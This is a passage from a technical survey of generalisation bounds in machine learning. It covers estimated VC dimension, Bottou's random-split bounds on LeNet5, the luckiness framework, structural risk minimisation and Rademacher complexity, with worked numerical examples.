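| 20 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.057 |

A learner that really minimised the number of mistakes would produce larger differences. By Cover's formula, linear classifiers through the origin produce exactly half of all labellings of $2d$ such points. When $d$ is large, they can fit almost any random labelling once a small share of the points is dropped. The largest difference at $n = d$ is therefore close to 1, while the curve gives 0.72, so the curve is not an upper bound on the quantity it is supposed to describe.

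### Putting the estimate into a risk bound

The safety margin that McDonald and colleagues add to an estimate $\hat d$ rests on a theorem about how far the estimate can stray from the true VC dimension. The theorem covers an experiment with $k$ sample sizes and $r$ repetitions at each, and assumes that $d$ is at most some known $M$. For a margin $s$ above a stated minimum, it gives

$$P\big(|\hat d - d| > s\big) \;\le\; \varphi = 13\exp\!\left(-\frac{r\,k\,c\,s^2}{36{,}864}\right),$$

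where $c$ measures how steeply the curve changes with $d$. The risk bound then uses $\hat d + s$ in place of $d$ and adds $\varphi$ to the failure probability. With $\hat d = 10$, $s = 1$, $\varphi = 0.01$ and 10,000 training examples, the gap is at most 0.099 at 95% confidence. If the user knew that $d$ was 10, it would be 0.095.

The allowance loosens the bound only slightly but requires a great deal of computation. Because the curve lies between 0 and 1, $c$ cannot exceed $1/M^2$. Even with $M = 20$, the theorem requires more than 100 million simulated data sets to reach $s = 1$ and $\varphi = 0.01$, with a separate training run for each.

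The simulated data must also be independent of the real training data. A more demanding assumption is that each measured average equals the curve plus mean-zero noise. McDonald and colleagues justify this by saying that the bound behind the curve is tight. More repetitions reduce the noise but do not correct a curve that is systematically too high or too low.

Mpoudeu (2017), in *Use Of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension in Model Selection*, also disputes the proof. He finds that one of its inequalities does not follow from the argument given for it, though he expects a corrected version of the theorem to hold. He also questions the derivation of the 1994 curve, which conditions on an event whose probability tends to zero, and reports that the algorithm was unstable in his trials. However, Mpoudeu and Clarke (2018), in *Model Selection via the VC Dimension*, credit McDonald and colleagues with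 proving that the estimate converges to the true dimension. They suggest that instability is the main reason few people adopted the method.

Part of the instability comes from the choice of sample sizes. In *Measuring the VC-Dimension Using Optimized Experimental Design*, Shao, Cherkassky and Li (2000) vary both the spacing of the sample sizes and the number of repetitions at each. In their simulations, this approach gives more accurate estimates than the uniform design of 1994.

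Mpoudeu and Clarke change the method more thoroughly and apply it to regression. They train one model on each half of the data, test it on the other half, and fit the curve $a\sqrt{(d/n)\ln(2\mathrm{e}n/d)}$ with both $a$ and $d$ free. In a simulation with 700 examples and 70 relevant variables, the estimate for the correct model was about 61. With 2,000 examples and better-chosen sample sizes, it was about 70. But when the model had fewer variables than the true one, the estimate equalled the smallest sample size in the design, which was 100 in the first simulation. Removing one variable hardly changes the capacity of a linear model, so the jump from 61 to 100 must reflect the smaller model's poor fit. This sensitivity to fit helps with choosing a model, which is their purpose, but it means the estimate cannot replace the VC dimension in a risk bound.

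### Is the curve the right shape?

The objection of Bottou, Cortes and Vapnik, that such a fit borrows its algebraic form from a loose bound, does apply to the 1994 curve. For large $\tau$ the curve approaches

$$0.175\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\tau)+1}{\tau}},$$

while the classical bound, without its confidence term, is 2.83 times the same square root. The two describe slightly different quantities, since one is an average difference between two halves and the other limits the gap from the true error. Still, the experiment in effect keeps the formula and makes its constant 16 times smaller. This would be harmless if the bound were too large by the same factor for every class, distribution and sample size, but nothing in its proof implies that.

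Thresholds on a line are a simple test case, because scanning the possible cut-offs finds the largest difference exactly. The expected largest difference is about $0.886/\sqrt{n}$ if every label is positive and about $1.128/\sqrt{n}$ if the labels are coin flips. With 1,000 examples in each half, the curve converts these values into capacities of about 2.5 and 4. Only the labels differ between the two cases, and the VC dimension of the class is 1.

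The constants in the theoretical bounds vary widely too. Vayatis and Azencott compare eight distribution-free bounds by the number $\gamma$ in their exponential factor $\exp(-\gamma m\varepsilon^2)$, which ranges from 1/32 in a bound by David Pollard to 2 in several others. A bound with a better exponent can have much worse factors outside the exponential. Kenneth Alexander's bound has $\gamma = 2$, but it also contains the factor $(m\varepsilon^2)^{2048d}$.

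These choices affect the dimension inferred from an observed gap. For a gap of 0.1 with 10,000 examples, using the classical capacity factor $(2\mathrm{e}m/d)^d$ and ignoring the confidence term, the implied dimension is 1.2 with $\gamma = 1/8$ and 26 with $\gamma = 2$. Vayatis and Azencott propose to estimate the dimension and the leading constant together by simulation, using an exponent suited to a restricted family of distributions. They describe this method as work in progress.

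One can also measure capacity without a theoretical curve. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) uses effective model complexity, which estimates the largest sample that a model can fit perfectly under a given training procedure. It depends on the optimiser, the regularisation and the architecture's parameterisation, and one can measure it with real labels, random labels or random inputs. It differs from the VC dimension even for simple models. By Cover's formula, a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions can usually fit random labels on nearly $2d$ Gaussian inputs. Effective model complexity measures what training can fit, but it does not by itself bound the error on new data.

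### Random splits of a fixed data set

Bottou, Cortes and Vapnik avoid the fitted curve by bounding the error on an actual test set instead of the true error. *Predicting Learning Curves without the Ground Truth Hypothesis* (Bottou, Le Cun and Vapnik, 1999) restates the result without assuming that a probability distribution generated the examples.

Bottou returned to the idea in 2014, starting from five reasons why VC bounds are loose. The bounds allow for the worst distribution and for hypotheses that a sensible learner would never return. The ghost-sample step loosens them further, as does replacing the number of labellings with an upper bound based on the VC dimension. The union bound is also loose if many of the bad events tend to happen together.

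Working with random splits of $2m$ fixed examples removes the ghost-sample step. To account for the distribution and exclude unused hypotheses, Bottou counts only what the learning algorithm produces on these examples. After each training run, he records an error pattern (he calls it a misclassification vector), which marks the examples among all $2m$ that the classifier gets wrong. Let $K$ be the number of different error patterns produced over all possible splits. The algorithm must be deterministic, so every run starts from the same initial weights.

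For a single pattern with overall error rate $\nu$, the only remaining question is how its mistakes divide between the two halves. This is the same as drawing half the marbles from an urn in which a share $\nu$ are red. The error rates of the halves differ by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\nu(1-\nu)\ln(2/\eta)}{m}}$$

in roughly a share $\eta$ of the splits. The set of $K$ patterns depends on the data and the algorithm but not on which split is used, so the union bound applies to it. For at most a share $K\eta$ of the splits, the classifier trained on one half has an error on the other half that differs from its training error by more than this amount.

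### LeNet5 on 1,000 digits

Bottou tested the method on LeNet5, a convolutional neural network with 60,000 parameters, using 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. For each of 1,000 random splits, he trained the network on 500 images and tested it on the other 500. The median training error was about 0.075 and the median test error about 0.14.

Setting $K\eta = 1/2$ gives a bound on the median test error. The VC dimension of the network exceeds the number of images, so the classical count includes all $2^{1000}$ patterns, or about $10^{301}$. This gives a bound of 1.25, which is vacuous. $K$ would have to be 62 to match the observed difference, but the bound grows slowly with $K$, and even $K = 10^8$ would give a bound of about 0.22.

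Bottou tried to find $K$ by counting. He stopped after 18,000 splits, each of which had produced a different pattern. If there were only $10^8$ patterns, that many splits would produce a repeat with probability of at least 80%, so $K$ is probably larger than $10^8$. However, this is a lower limit, and a valid bound needs an upper one. The only obvious upper limit is the number of possible splits, about $10^{299}$, which gives almost the same vacuous result as the classical count.

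The patterns were similar. Two of them typically disagreed on about 75 of the 1,000 images, compared with about 180 if the same number of mistakes had fallen at random. Most images were either always classified correctly or always misclassified, whichever split Bottou used. The bad events for different patterns therefore overlap heavily, which makes the union bound very loose. Bottou connects this with sample compression bounds, which depend on how many training examples are needed to determine the classifier. An early example bounds the expected error by roughly the fraction of training points that are support vectors, the points that fix the position of the boundary.

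Similar patterns can share a term in the union bound. If two patterns disagree on at most $c$ images, their differences between test and training error are within $c/m$ of each other. Bottou went through the patterns in turn and made each one a new centre unless it disagreed with an existing centre on at most $c$ images. If $N$ centres cover all the patterns, the bound uses $N$ in place of $K$ and adds $c/m$ to the allowed difference.

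After 10,000 splits, one centre was enough for $c = 120$, while $c = 50$ required 3,317. Some patterns from the remaining splits may lie outside this cover. Bottou limits their share by counting how many further splits in a row produce no new centre, and adds that share to the failure probability. For $c$ below 50, he could not show that the share was small enough. If the share is negligible at $c = 50$, the bound on the median test error is about 0.28, about twice the observed 0.14. Requiring the bound to hold for 95% of splits instead of half would raise it only to about 0.29. At $c = 120$, the median bound is about 0.36, because the added term $c/m$ is 0.24.

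Computing these bounds takes thousands of training runs, and recording the error patterns requires the labels of the test images. Anyone who has those labels can compute the test error directly. Bottou accepts this criticism and defends the work as a way to understand which steps make the bounds loose. He recommends using held-out examples to estimate the error on new data. If a particular classifier has an error rate of 0.14 on 500 held-out images, and the images are independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its true error by 0.195 at 95% confidence.

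### Random splits and future data

A guarantee over random splits covers only the examples in the data set. It holds for most ways of dividing them, so it fails if the user picks a split after seeing the results. It also applies only to classifiers trained on half the data. Bottou considers a learner that fits polynomials whose degree grows with the number of training examples. Such a learner might do well on random splits and still overfit when trained on the whole data set.

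Extending results from a sample to new examples requires independence. Random splitting makes the examples exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, but exchangeable examples need not be independent draws from one distribution. In Bottou's illustration, each sample comes entirely from one of two normal distributions, chosen with equal probability. The average of a large sample is close to the centre of the chosen distribution, and random halves of the sample have similar averages. But the expected value over both possibilities lies midway between the two centres, and more data from the same sample would not reveal this.

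Bottou thinks this situation is common, because uncontrolled conditions affect all data collection. For instance, if all 1,000 digits came from one scanner, both halves of every split would share its peculiarities. The bound of 0.28 would still hold for the splits, but the error on images from another scanner could be much higher.

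## The luckiness framework: ranking hypotheses by the sample

In the empirical bounds described so far, the size of the penalty depends on the sample, but the user still has to fix the hypothesis class in advance. In practice, people often find a rule that fits, notice that it is simple, and want a smaller penalty as a result. The luckiness framework allows this if the user decides before seeing the data how to measure simplicity.

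### A class chosen after the fact

Suppose every label is a fair coin flip, independent of the input, and inputs never repeat. Every rule then has a true error of 0.5. A learner stores its 10,000 training examples and returns the rule $h_S$, which gives the stored label for each training input and $+1$ for every other input. It then takes $\{h_S\}$ as its hypothesis class.

The true error is 0.5 on every sample. But the training error is 0, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single hypothesis seems to limit the true error to 0.014 with 95% confidence. This bound fails on every sample instead of on at most 5% of them.

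The inequality fails because the rule depends on the sample. The double sample gives the correct count. Suppose 20,000 examples, 10,000 of them negative, are split at random into $S$ and $S'$. After training on $S$, the memoriser misclassifies exactly the negative examples in $S'$. Any subset of the negative examples can end up in $S'$, so the possible splits give $2^{10{,}000}$ different patterns of mistakes, and the union bound has to cover all of them rather than the one the learner counted.

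### Structural risk minimisation

Structural risk minimisation lets the data choose among classes but not define them. Before seeing any data, the user lists classes $H_1, H_2, \ldots$ with VC dimensions $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ and gives each a positive weight $w_k$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The classical bound holds for $H_k$ with failure probability $w_k\delta$. These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis in every class satisfies

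$$L(h) \;\le\; \hat L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{8}{m}\left(d_k \ln\frac{2\mathrm{e}m}{d_k} + \ln\frac{4}{w_k\delta}\right)} \qquad \text{for } h \in H_k.$$

The learner returns the hypothesis for which the right-hand side of the bound is smallest. Bartlett and colleagues describe this as the best trade-off between how well a class can approximate the truth and a distribution-free upper bound on its estimation error. Lecture notes from UBC say it is more common to try several classes and choose between them on a validation set.

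Choosing the class after seeing the data increases the penalty only slightly. Let $H_k$ contain the linear classifiers through the origin that use only the first $k$ of 1,000 features, and give each class a weight of 1/1,000. With 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, the penalty for $H_{10}$ is 0.279, compared with 0.269 if the user had chosen $H_{10}$ in advance.

Now suppose the user first uses the data to find the ten features that best predict the labels, and puts those at the front of the list. The penalty of 0.279 is no longer justified, because the proof adds up the failure probabilities of fixed classes and $H_{10}$ now depends on the sample. One valid remedy is to list every set of ten features in advance. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ such sets, and sharing $\delta$ equally among them gives a penalty of 0.34.

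Ranking hypotheses by simplicity before seeing the sample is awkward when a hypothesis's simplicity depends on that sample. For example, a linear classifier may be far from every point in one sample but pass close to points in another, so no fixed ranking can place it correctly for both.

### Luckiness functions

*Structural Risk Minimization over Data-Dependent Hierarchies* (Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett, Williamson and Anthony, 1998) extended structural risk minimisation to hierarchies that depend on the data. It followed a 1996 conference paper by the same group, *A Framework for Structural Risk Minimisation*.

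The user fixes a hypothesis class $H$ and a luckiness function $L(S,h)$, which scores how simple $h$ looks on the sample $S$. (With two arguments, $L$ is the luckiness. With one, it is still the true error.) The score may depend on the examples in any way except through their order. The lucky set of $h$ on $S$ contains every hypothesis that scores at least as well:

$$H(h,S) = \{g \in H : L(S,g) \ge L(S,h)\}.$$

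Philips (2005), in *Data-Dependent Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, describes the resulting bounds as formulated before the data arrive and evaluated afterwards.

A good score on the training sample is not enough, because the learner may have achieved it by overfitting. The score must also say something about the ghost sample. Let $N(h)$ be the number of labellings that the lucky set of $h$ on the double sample, $H(h, S \cup S')$, produces on those $2m$ points. The framework requires a function $\omega$ such that, for every distribution and every $q$,

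$$P\big(\exists h \in H : N(h) > \omega(L(S,h), m, q)\big) \;\le\; q.$$

The learner can evaluate $\omega$, which depends only on the luckiness on $S$, but not the count $N(h)$, which also depends on the unseen half. The 1998 article calls this kind of condition probable smoothness, and later work calls it $\omega$-smallness. Philips measures the lucky set by its packing number, the largest number of its members that all differ from one another by at least some minimum amount. This extends the condition to real-valued losses and gives essentially the same count for plus and minus labels.

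Suppose luckiness is defined to favour the memoriser. Let $H$ contain every rule that labels a finite set of points negative and all others positive. A rule has luckiness 1 if its negative points are exactly the negative examples in the sample, and 0 otherwise. On $S$, only the memoriser's rule has luckiness 1, so its lucky set has one member. If $S'$ adds even one negative example, the rule's luckiness on the double sample is 0. Its lucky set there is the whole class, which produces all $2^{20{,}000}$ labellings of 20,000 distinct inputs. The condition therefore requires $\omega$ to be at least $2^{20{,}000}$ at luckiness 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

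### The bound and its proof

Choose a whole number $b$ in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis that makes no training mistakes and has $\omega(L(S,h), m, \delta/4) \le 2^b$ satisfies

$$L(h) \;\le\; \frac{2}{m}\left(b + \log_2\frac{4}{\delta}\right).$$

The proof starts with the ghost sample $S'$. If such a hypothesis has true error above $\varepsilon$, it makes at least $\varepsilon m/2$ mistakes on $S'$ with probability at least one half. So the probability that such a hypothesis with true error above $\varepsilon$ exists is at most twice the probability that some such hypothesis makes no mistakes on $S$ and at least $\varepsilon m/2$ on $S'$.

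By the condition on $\omega$, all these hypotheses have $N(h) \le 2^b$, except with probability $\delta/4$. A single number ranks all the hypotheses on a given double sample, so their lucky sets are nested. Among the lucky sets of all hypotheses in $H$ with $N(h) \le 2^b$, the largest contains the others, so together these hypotheses produce at most $2^b$ labellings. This set of hypotheses depends on the $2m$ examples but not on how they are split.

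The split can therefore be random, as in the classical proof. If a labelling makes at least $\varepsilon m/2$ mistakes, they all fall in $S'$ with probability at most $2^{-\varepsilon m/2}$. The total failure probability is at most $2(\delta/4 + 2^{\,b - \varepsilon m/2})$, which equals $\delta$ for the $\varepsilon$ in the bound.

The argument works only if the sets are nested. Otherwise, each hypothesis could have its own single-member set while the union of these sets was the whole class, which would repeat the memoriser's mistake.

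With 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, the bound is 0.021 for $b = 100$ and 0.20 for $b = 1{,}000$, and it becomes vacuous near $b = 5{,}000$. Philips proves a version that allows training mistakes, in which the gap is at most $C\sqrt{(b/m)\log(1/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-12\delta$. The constant $C$ is unspecified, so this version gives a rate but no numerical bound.

### Paying for a value read from the sample

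The theorem holds for one $b$ chosen in advance, but the learner finds out how lucky it was only from the sample. Stratifying solves this by applying the theorem separately to each value of $b$, with its own share of $\delta$. About 5,000 values of $b$ give a useful bound here. Dividing $\delta$ equally among them replaces $\delta$ by $\delta/5{,}000$, which adds $\log_2 5{,}000 \approx 12.3$ inside the bracket and raises the bound for $b = 100$ from 0.021 to 0.024. Because $\omega$ also depends on $\delta$, the smaller share may increase $b$ slightly.

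The same penalty appears in other bounds. Herbrich, Graepel and Williamson (2004), in *The Structure of Version Space*, bound the error of the perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts a linear classifier each time it misclassifies a training example. Their complexity term is $\kappa$, a sample-dependent limit on how many examples the algorithm uses to build its classifier. They divide the confidence among the possible values of $\kappa$, which number at most $m$. This adds $\ln(m)/(m-\kappa)$ to the bound, or about 0.001 for 10,000 examples and small $\kappa$.

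Structural risk minimisation is the case of the framework in which luckiness does not depend on the sample. If the classes are nested and a hypothesis has luckiness $-k$ when $H_k is the first class to contain it, its lucky set is $H_k$ on every sample. The growth function of $H_k$ at $2m$ points then serves as $\omega$, and the condition always holds.

### The sample VC dimension as luckiness

The sample VC dimension $C(S)$ gives a luckiness function that ignores the hypothesis. The function is $L(S,h) = -C(S)$, so a sample is lucky when the class shatters only small subsets of it. On a given sample, every hypothesis has the same score, so every lucky set is the whole class. The condition requires $C(S)$ to bound the number of labellings of the double sample $S \cup S'$. By Sauer's lemma, it is enough for $C(S)$ to bound $C(S \cup S')$.

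As Philips explains, the crucial step is to show that the value on the double sample is rarely much more than a constant times the value on $S$. This can come from the concentration of the sample VC dimension, but a random split gives it more directly. Let $W$ be a largest shattered subset of the double sample, with $c$ points. About half of $W$ falls in $S$, and the class shatters that part too, so $C(S)$ is at least the number of points of $W$ in $S$. By Hoeffding's inequality for sampling without replacement, that number is below $c/2 - \sqrt{c\ln(1/q)/2}$ with probability at most $q$. Solving for $c$ shows that, with probability at least $1-q$,

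$$C(S \cup S') \;\le\; 2C(S) + a + \sqrt{a^2 + 4a\,C(S)}, \qquad a = \ln(1/q).$$

Substituting this limit into Sauer's lemma gives $\omega$. The double sample fixes the number of labellings for all hypotheses at once, so no stratification is needed. Whenever the inequality above holds, the penalty computed from $C(S)$ is at least as large as the penalty needed for that number of labellings.

The table gives the results for 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, with $q = 0.0125$. The last column uses the sharper inequality with exponent $-m\varepsilon^2$ and allows any training error.

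| Sample VC dimension of $S$ | Limit for the double sample | Bound on true error, no training mistakes | Bound on the gap, any training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 0.043 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 38 | 0.081 | 0.17 |
| 28 | 82 | 0.155 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 246 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

For linear classifiers, where $C(S)$ is the rank of the inputs, the earlier argument using the mean rank gave gaps of 0.22 for rank 10 and 0.28 for rank 28. The direct argument gives 0.17 and 0.23 because it does not estimate the mean. The direct argument does not cover other double samples from the same distribution, but the bound does not depend on them.

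With 1,000 features, even a rank of 100 improves on the worst-case gap of 0.63. For thresholds on a line, the ordinary VC dimension still gives the smaller bound.

### Scores that differ between hypotheses

The framework was meant for scores that also distinguish between hypotheses. The best-known is the margin of a linear classifier, which is its distance from the closest training point. Philips mentions another, sparsity luckiness, based on how many training examples are needed to reconstruct the classifier. Such a score can give a small generalisation bound even when the class shatters the sample, provided the learner finds a hypothesis that ranks near the top.

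New pairs of luckiness and $\omega$ functions are hard to find. Philips calls the condition on $\omega$ quite technical and says that there is no general recipe for them, so they depend on the algorithm designer's intuition. Even a reasonable-looking simplicity score gives no guarantee unless the condition is proved.

Mendelson and Philips (2004), in *On the Importance of Small Coordinate Projections*, attribute the framework's validity to two properties. The data-dependent set of hypotheses must allow the two half-samples to be exchanged, and its behaviour on random samples must be simple with high probability. The same properties explain several other data-dependent bounds, including those for algorithmic luckiness, a variant that ranks only the hypotheses the learning algorithm can output. Philips acknowledges that this more general theory has not produced structurally new learning results.

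### Classes built from the sample

In *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes*, Cannon, Ettinger and colleagues (2002) use the sample to define the class itself, $F(S)$. The learner then picks the member of $F(S)$ with the fewest training mistakes.

The memoriser does this too, with $F(S) = \{h_S\}$, so the bound must count more than $F(S)$ itself. Philips describes how the proof restores the symmetry between the halves, a device that Gat had also used in 1999. Form the class that each possible half of the double sample would have produced, and take the union of them all. This union does not depend on which half was the training sample. If it never produces more than $K$ labellings on $2m$ points, the classical argument in its sharper form limits the gap to

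$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln(4/\delta)}{m}}.$$

For the memoriser, $K$ is at least $2^{10{,}000}$ with 10,000 examples. This gives a bound of 0.83, which is consistent with the memoriser's true error of 0.5.

Other rules for building a class give much smaller bounds. One takes, for each ordered pair of training inputs $u$ and $v$, the classifier that labels a point positive if it is closer to $u$ than to $v$. A sample of 10,000 gives about 100 million classifiers. The union over all halves uses pairs from all 20,000 points, so $K$ is about 400 million and the gap is at most 0.049. This bound holds for any number of features, whereas the bound for all linear classifiers on 1,000 features is 0.63.

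The restricted class may fit the data much worse than the best linear classifier does. But a computer can try all 100 million candidates, while finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is hard in general. Cannon and colleagues use their theory to study this trade-off between performance and computation, and obtain a family of classifiers with efficient learning procedures and bounds that do not depend on the dimension. They also extend structural risk minimisation to data-dependent hierarchies and prove that the extended method is consistent.

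### Counting classes instead of weighting them

Structural risk minimisation has a further weakness when the list of classes is infinite. The weights must add up to at most 1, so classes far down the list have tiny weights and large penalties, even if they are simple on the actual data. *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (Pour and Ben-David, 2025) replaces the weights with a count of the classes that the sample distinguishes.

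Two classes are equivalent on a set of points if they produce the same labellings on every subset of it. For a collection of classes, $\tau(S)$ is the number of non-equivalent classes on $S$. Grouping hypotheses into larger or smaller classes shifts complexity between $\tau(S)$ and the VC dimension. If all the hypotheses form one class, $\tau(S)$ is 1 and the VC dimension is that of the whole class. If each hypothesis is its own class, every VC dimension is 0 and $\tau(S)$ equals the full shatter count $T(S)$. The memoriser example used the VC dimension of 0 without accounting for $\tau(S)$.

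Their main data-dependent theorem gives a learner whose true error, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is at most

$$\min_{H}\left[L(H) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\big(d_H + \log \tau\big)\log^2 m + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}\right)\right],$$

where the minimum runs over the classes in the collection and $L(H)$ is the lowest true error in $H$. The term $d_H$ is the effective VC dimension of $H$ for $m$ points with $q = \delta/4$, and $\tau$ is likewise the level that $\tau(S)$ exceeds with probability at most $\delta/4$.

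The learner trains a separate predictor for each class on various subsets of the sample and tests each predictor on the examples left out, rather than using uniform convergence. It returns the predictor that best combines low error with a small training subset. A class that is simple on the data needs only a small subset, so it gets a small penalty regardless of where it would have ranked in a list.

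One of their examples starts from a hierarchical clustering, a tree that begins with every input in its own cluster and merges clusters until only one remains. The user expects inputs in the same cluster to share a label but does not know which level of the tree to trust. Each level defines a class of partial rules, which may leave some inputs undecided but must give the same label to all the inputs they decide within a cluster. An undecided input counts as a mistake. The tree can have as many levels as there are possible inputs. But two levels differ on a sample of $m$ points only if some merge between them joins clusters that both contain sample points, and at most $m-1$ merges do this. So $\tau(S)$ is at most $m$.

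In this example the advantage over ordinary weights is small. With a million levels, equal weights require $\log_2 10^6$, or about 20 bits, compared with about 13 bits for $\tau(S) \le 10{,}000$. The difference matters more for a continuous family, such as rules that must agree on any two inputs closer than $r$, for every $r \ge 0$. Structural risk minimisation requires the user to choose a grid of values for $r$ in advance, whereas the sample divides all possible values of $r$ into groups, whose number grows only as $m^2$.

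Pour and Ben-David also construct a collection on which structural risk minimisation fails. For every sample size, some distribution makes it return a rule with true error 0.5 with probability at least $1-\delta$, while their learner's error tends to zero at a rate of about $\log(m)/\sqrt{m}$. This holds even if the penalty uses the effective VC dimension, because the weights alone cause the failure. How far down the list the good class must be for this to happen depends on the weights. The weight $w_k$ adds $(2/m)\log_2(1/w_k)$ to the zero-error bound, which makes the bound vacuous for 10,000 examples once $w_k$ is below $2^{-5{,}000}$. Weights of $2^{-k}$ reach that threshold at class 5,000, but weights of $1/(k(k+1))$ reach it only at about class $2^{2{,}500}$.

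The theorem is less useful for certifying a trained model. Its constant is unspecified, and $\log^2 m$, using natural logarithms, is about 85 for 10,000 examples. The learner benefits from a favourable distribution even when the distribution is unknown, but the user cannot compute the bound from the sample because the bound contains the effective VC dimension.

### Checking a claimed bound

A reader can check a bound of this kind by identifying what the user fixed before seeing the data, what they chose using the data, and which step of the proof accounts for that choice.

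Suppose someone trains a decision tree on 10,000 examples, using 100 yes-or-no features fixed in advance. The resulting tree has 12 leaves, a number not chosen beforehand, and makes no training mistakes. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{30}$ trees with 12 leaves on these features, and a union bound over them limits the true error to 0.0073 at 95% confidence. That bound would be valid if the number of leaves had been fixed before training. Dividing the 5% failure probability $\delta$ equally among 10,000 possible sizes accounts for learning the size from the result, and raises the bound to 0.0082.

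If the user picked the 100 features from 10,000 after looking at the labels, neither figure is valid. The union bound must then run over trees that use any of the 10,000 features, which gives 0.013. If the software created features from the training examples, such as "this input is identical to example 17", no list made in advance contains them. The count then has to include every tree the software could have built from any half of the double sample.

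## Rademacher complexity and related penalties

Bottou's digit experiments showed how loose a union bound can be when many of the patterns it counts are nearly identical. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match labels chosen by coin flips instead of counting patterns, so a class with many similar labellings can still have a small complexity.

### Definition and a three-point example

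Attach to each training input $x_i$ an independent random sign $\sigma_i$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The empirical Rademacher complexity of the class $H$ on the sample $S$ is

$$\hat R_S(H) = \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\max_{h \in H}\big(\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \cdots + \sigma_m h(x_m)\big)\Big].$$

Each term of the sum is $+1$ if the hypothesis matches the random sign and $-1$ if it does not, so a hypothesis that gets a fraction $e$ of the signs wrong averages $1 - 2e$ per point. The complexity does not depend on the true labels. It is 1 minus twice the lowest training error the class can achieve on random labels, averaged over draws of those labels. It is 0 for a single hypothesis and 1 for a class that shatters the sample.

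On three points, listed from left to right, thresholds on a line produce the labellings $+++$, $++-$, $+--$ and $---$. Of the eight equally likely sign patterns, thresholds match four exactly, for a score of 1, and get one point wrong on each of the other four, for a score of $1/3$. The complexity is the average score, $2/3$.

For a larger sample, the running sum of the signs from left to right is a random walk. The complexity is $2/m$ times the expected maximum of this walk, including its start at 0. This is about $1.6/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.016 for 10,000 examples.

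### The bound in three steps

Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar derive the standard bound in their textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*. Let $\Phi(S)$ be the largest value of $L(h) - \hat L_S(h)$ over all $h$ in the class.

Step 1 shows that $\Phi(S)$ stays close to its mean. Replacing one example changes every training error by at most $1/m$, so it changes $\Phi(S)$ by at most $1/m$. By McDiarmid's inequality, $\Phi(S)$ exceeds its mean by more than $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$ with probability at most $\delta/2$. This inequality was too weak for the sample VC dimension, but here the deviation it allows is only of order $1/\sqrt{m}$.

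Step 2 bounds the mean using a ghost sample $S'$. The true error of a hypothesis is its expected error on $S'$, and the largest of several averages is at most the average of the largest, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{h \in H}\big(\hat L_{S'}(h) - \hat L_S(h)\big)\Big].$$

Swapping the $i$-th examples of $S$ and $S'$ reverses the sign of their contribution but leaves the distribution unchanged. We can therefore multiply each contribution by a random sign $\sigma_i$ without changing the expectation. Maximising over hypotheses separately for $S$ and $S'$ cannot decrease the result, and gives two equal terms. Each is the expected complexity of the hypotheses' mistakes, recorded as 0 or 1. The recorded value is $(1 - y\,h(x))/2$, so the mistakes have half the complexity of the predicted labels, and the two terms add up to the expected value of $\hat R_S(H)$.

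Step 3 replaces this expected value with the value on the actual sample. Changing one input changes $\hat R_S(H)$ by at most $2/m$, so a second use of McDiarmid's inequality costs $2\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis in the class satisfies

$$L(h) \;\le\; \hat L_S(h) + \hat R_S(H) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and the user must fix the class before seeing them. With 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, the last term is 0.041, which brings the penalty for thresholds to 0.057. Step 3 is unnecessary for thresholds, because their complexity is at most 0.016 on every sample of this size. The first two steps alone give a penalty of 0.028, smaller than the 0.038 from the sharper version of the classical inequality.

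The constants in these bounds vary between sources because the definitions of Rademacher complexity vary. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) includes a factor of 2 and an absolute value in the definition, so its bound contains half the complexity.

### Massart's lemma

Massart's lemma connects the complexity to the shatter count. Let $A$ be a finite set of vectors, none longer than $r$. Then

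$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\max_{a \in A} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i a_i\right] \;\le\; \frac{r\sqrt{2\ln|A|}}{m}.$$

To prove the lemma, let $Z$ be the maximum of the sums before dividing by $m$, and let $t > 0$. By Jensen's inequality, $\mathrm{e}^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{e}^{tZ}]$. Replacing the maximum with a sum over all the vectors bounds this expectation by $|A|\,\mathrm{e}^{t^2r^2/2}$, because the signs are independent and each contributes a factor of at most $\mathrm{e}^{t^2a_i^2/2}$. Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \ln|A|/t + tr^2/2$, and minimising over $t$ and dividing by $m$ gives the lemma.

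A labelling of $m$ points is a vector of plus and minus ones, with length $\sqrt{m}$. Hence

$$\hat R_S(H) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T(S)}{m}}.$$

Thresholds produce 10,001 labellings of 10,000 points, so the lemma bounds their complexity by 0.043 and the full penalty by 0.084. The exact complexity was 0.016, so the lemma's bound on the complexity is 2.7 times the exact value.

Substituting the lemma into the bound also improves on the empirical shatter-count theorem of Boucheron and colleagues. It reduces the factor in front of $\ln T(S)$ from 6 to 2 and the coefficient of the confidence term from 5 to about 2.1. The older penalty is never smaller, for any class or sample.

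### Comparison with VC bounds

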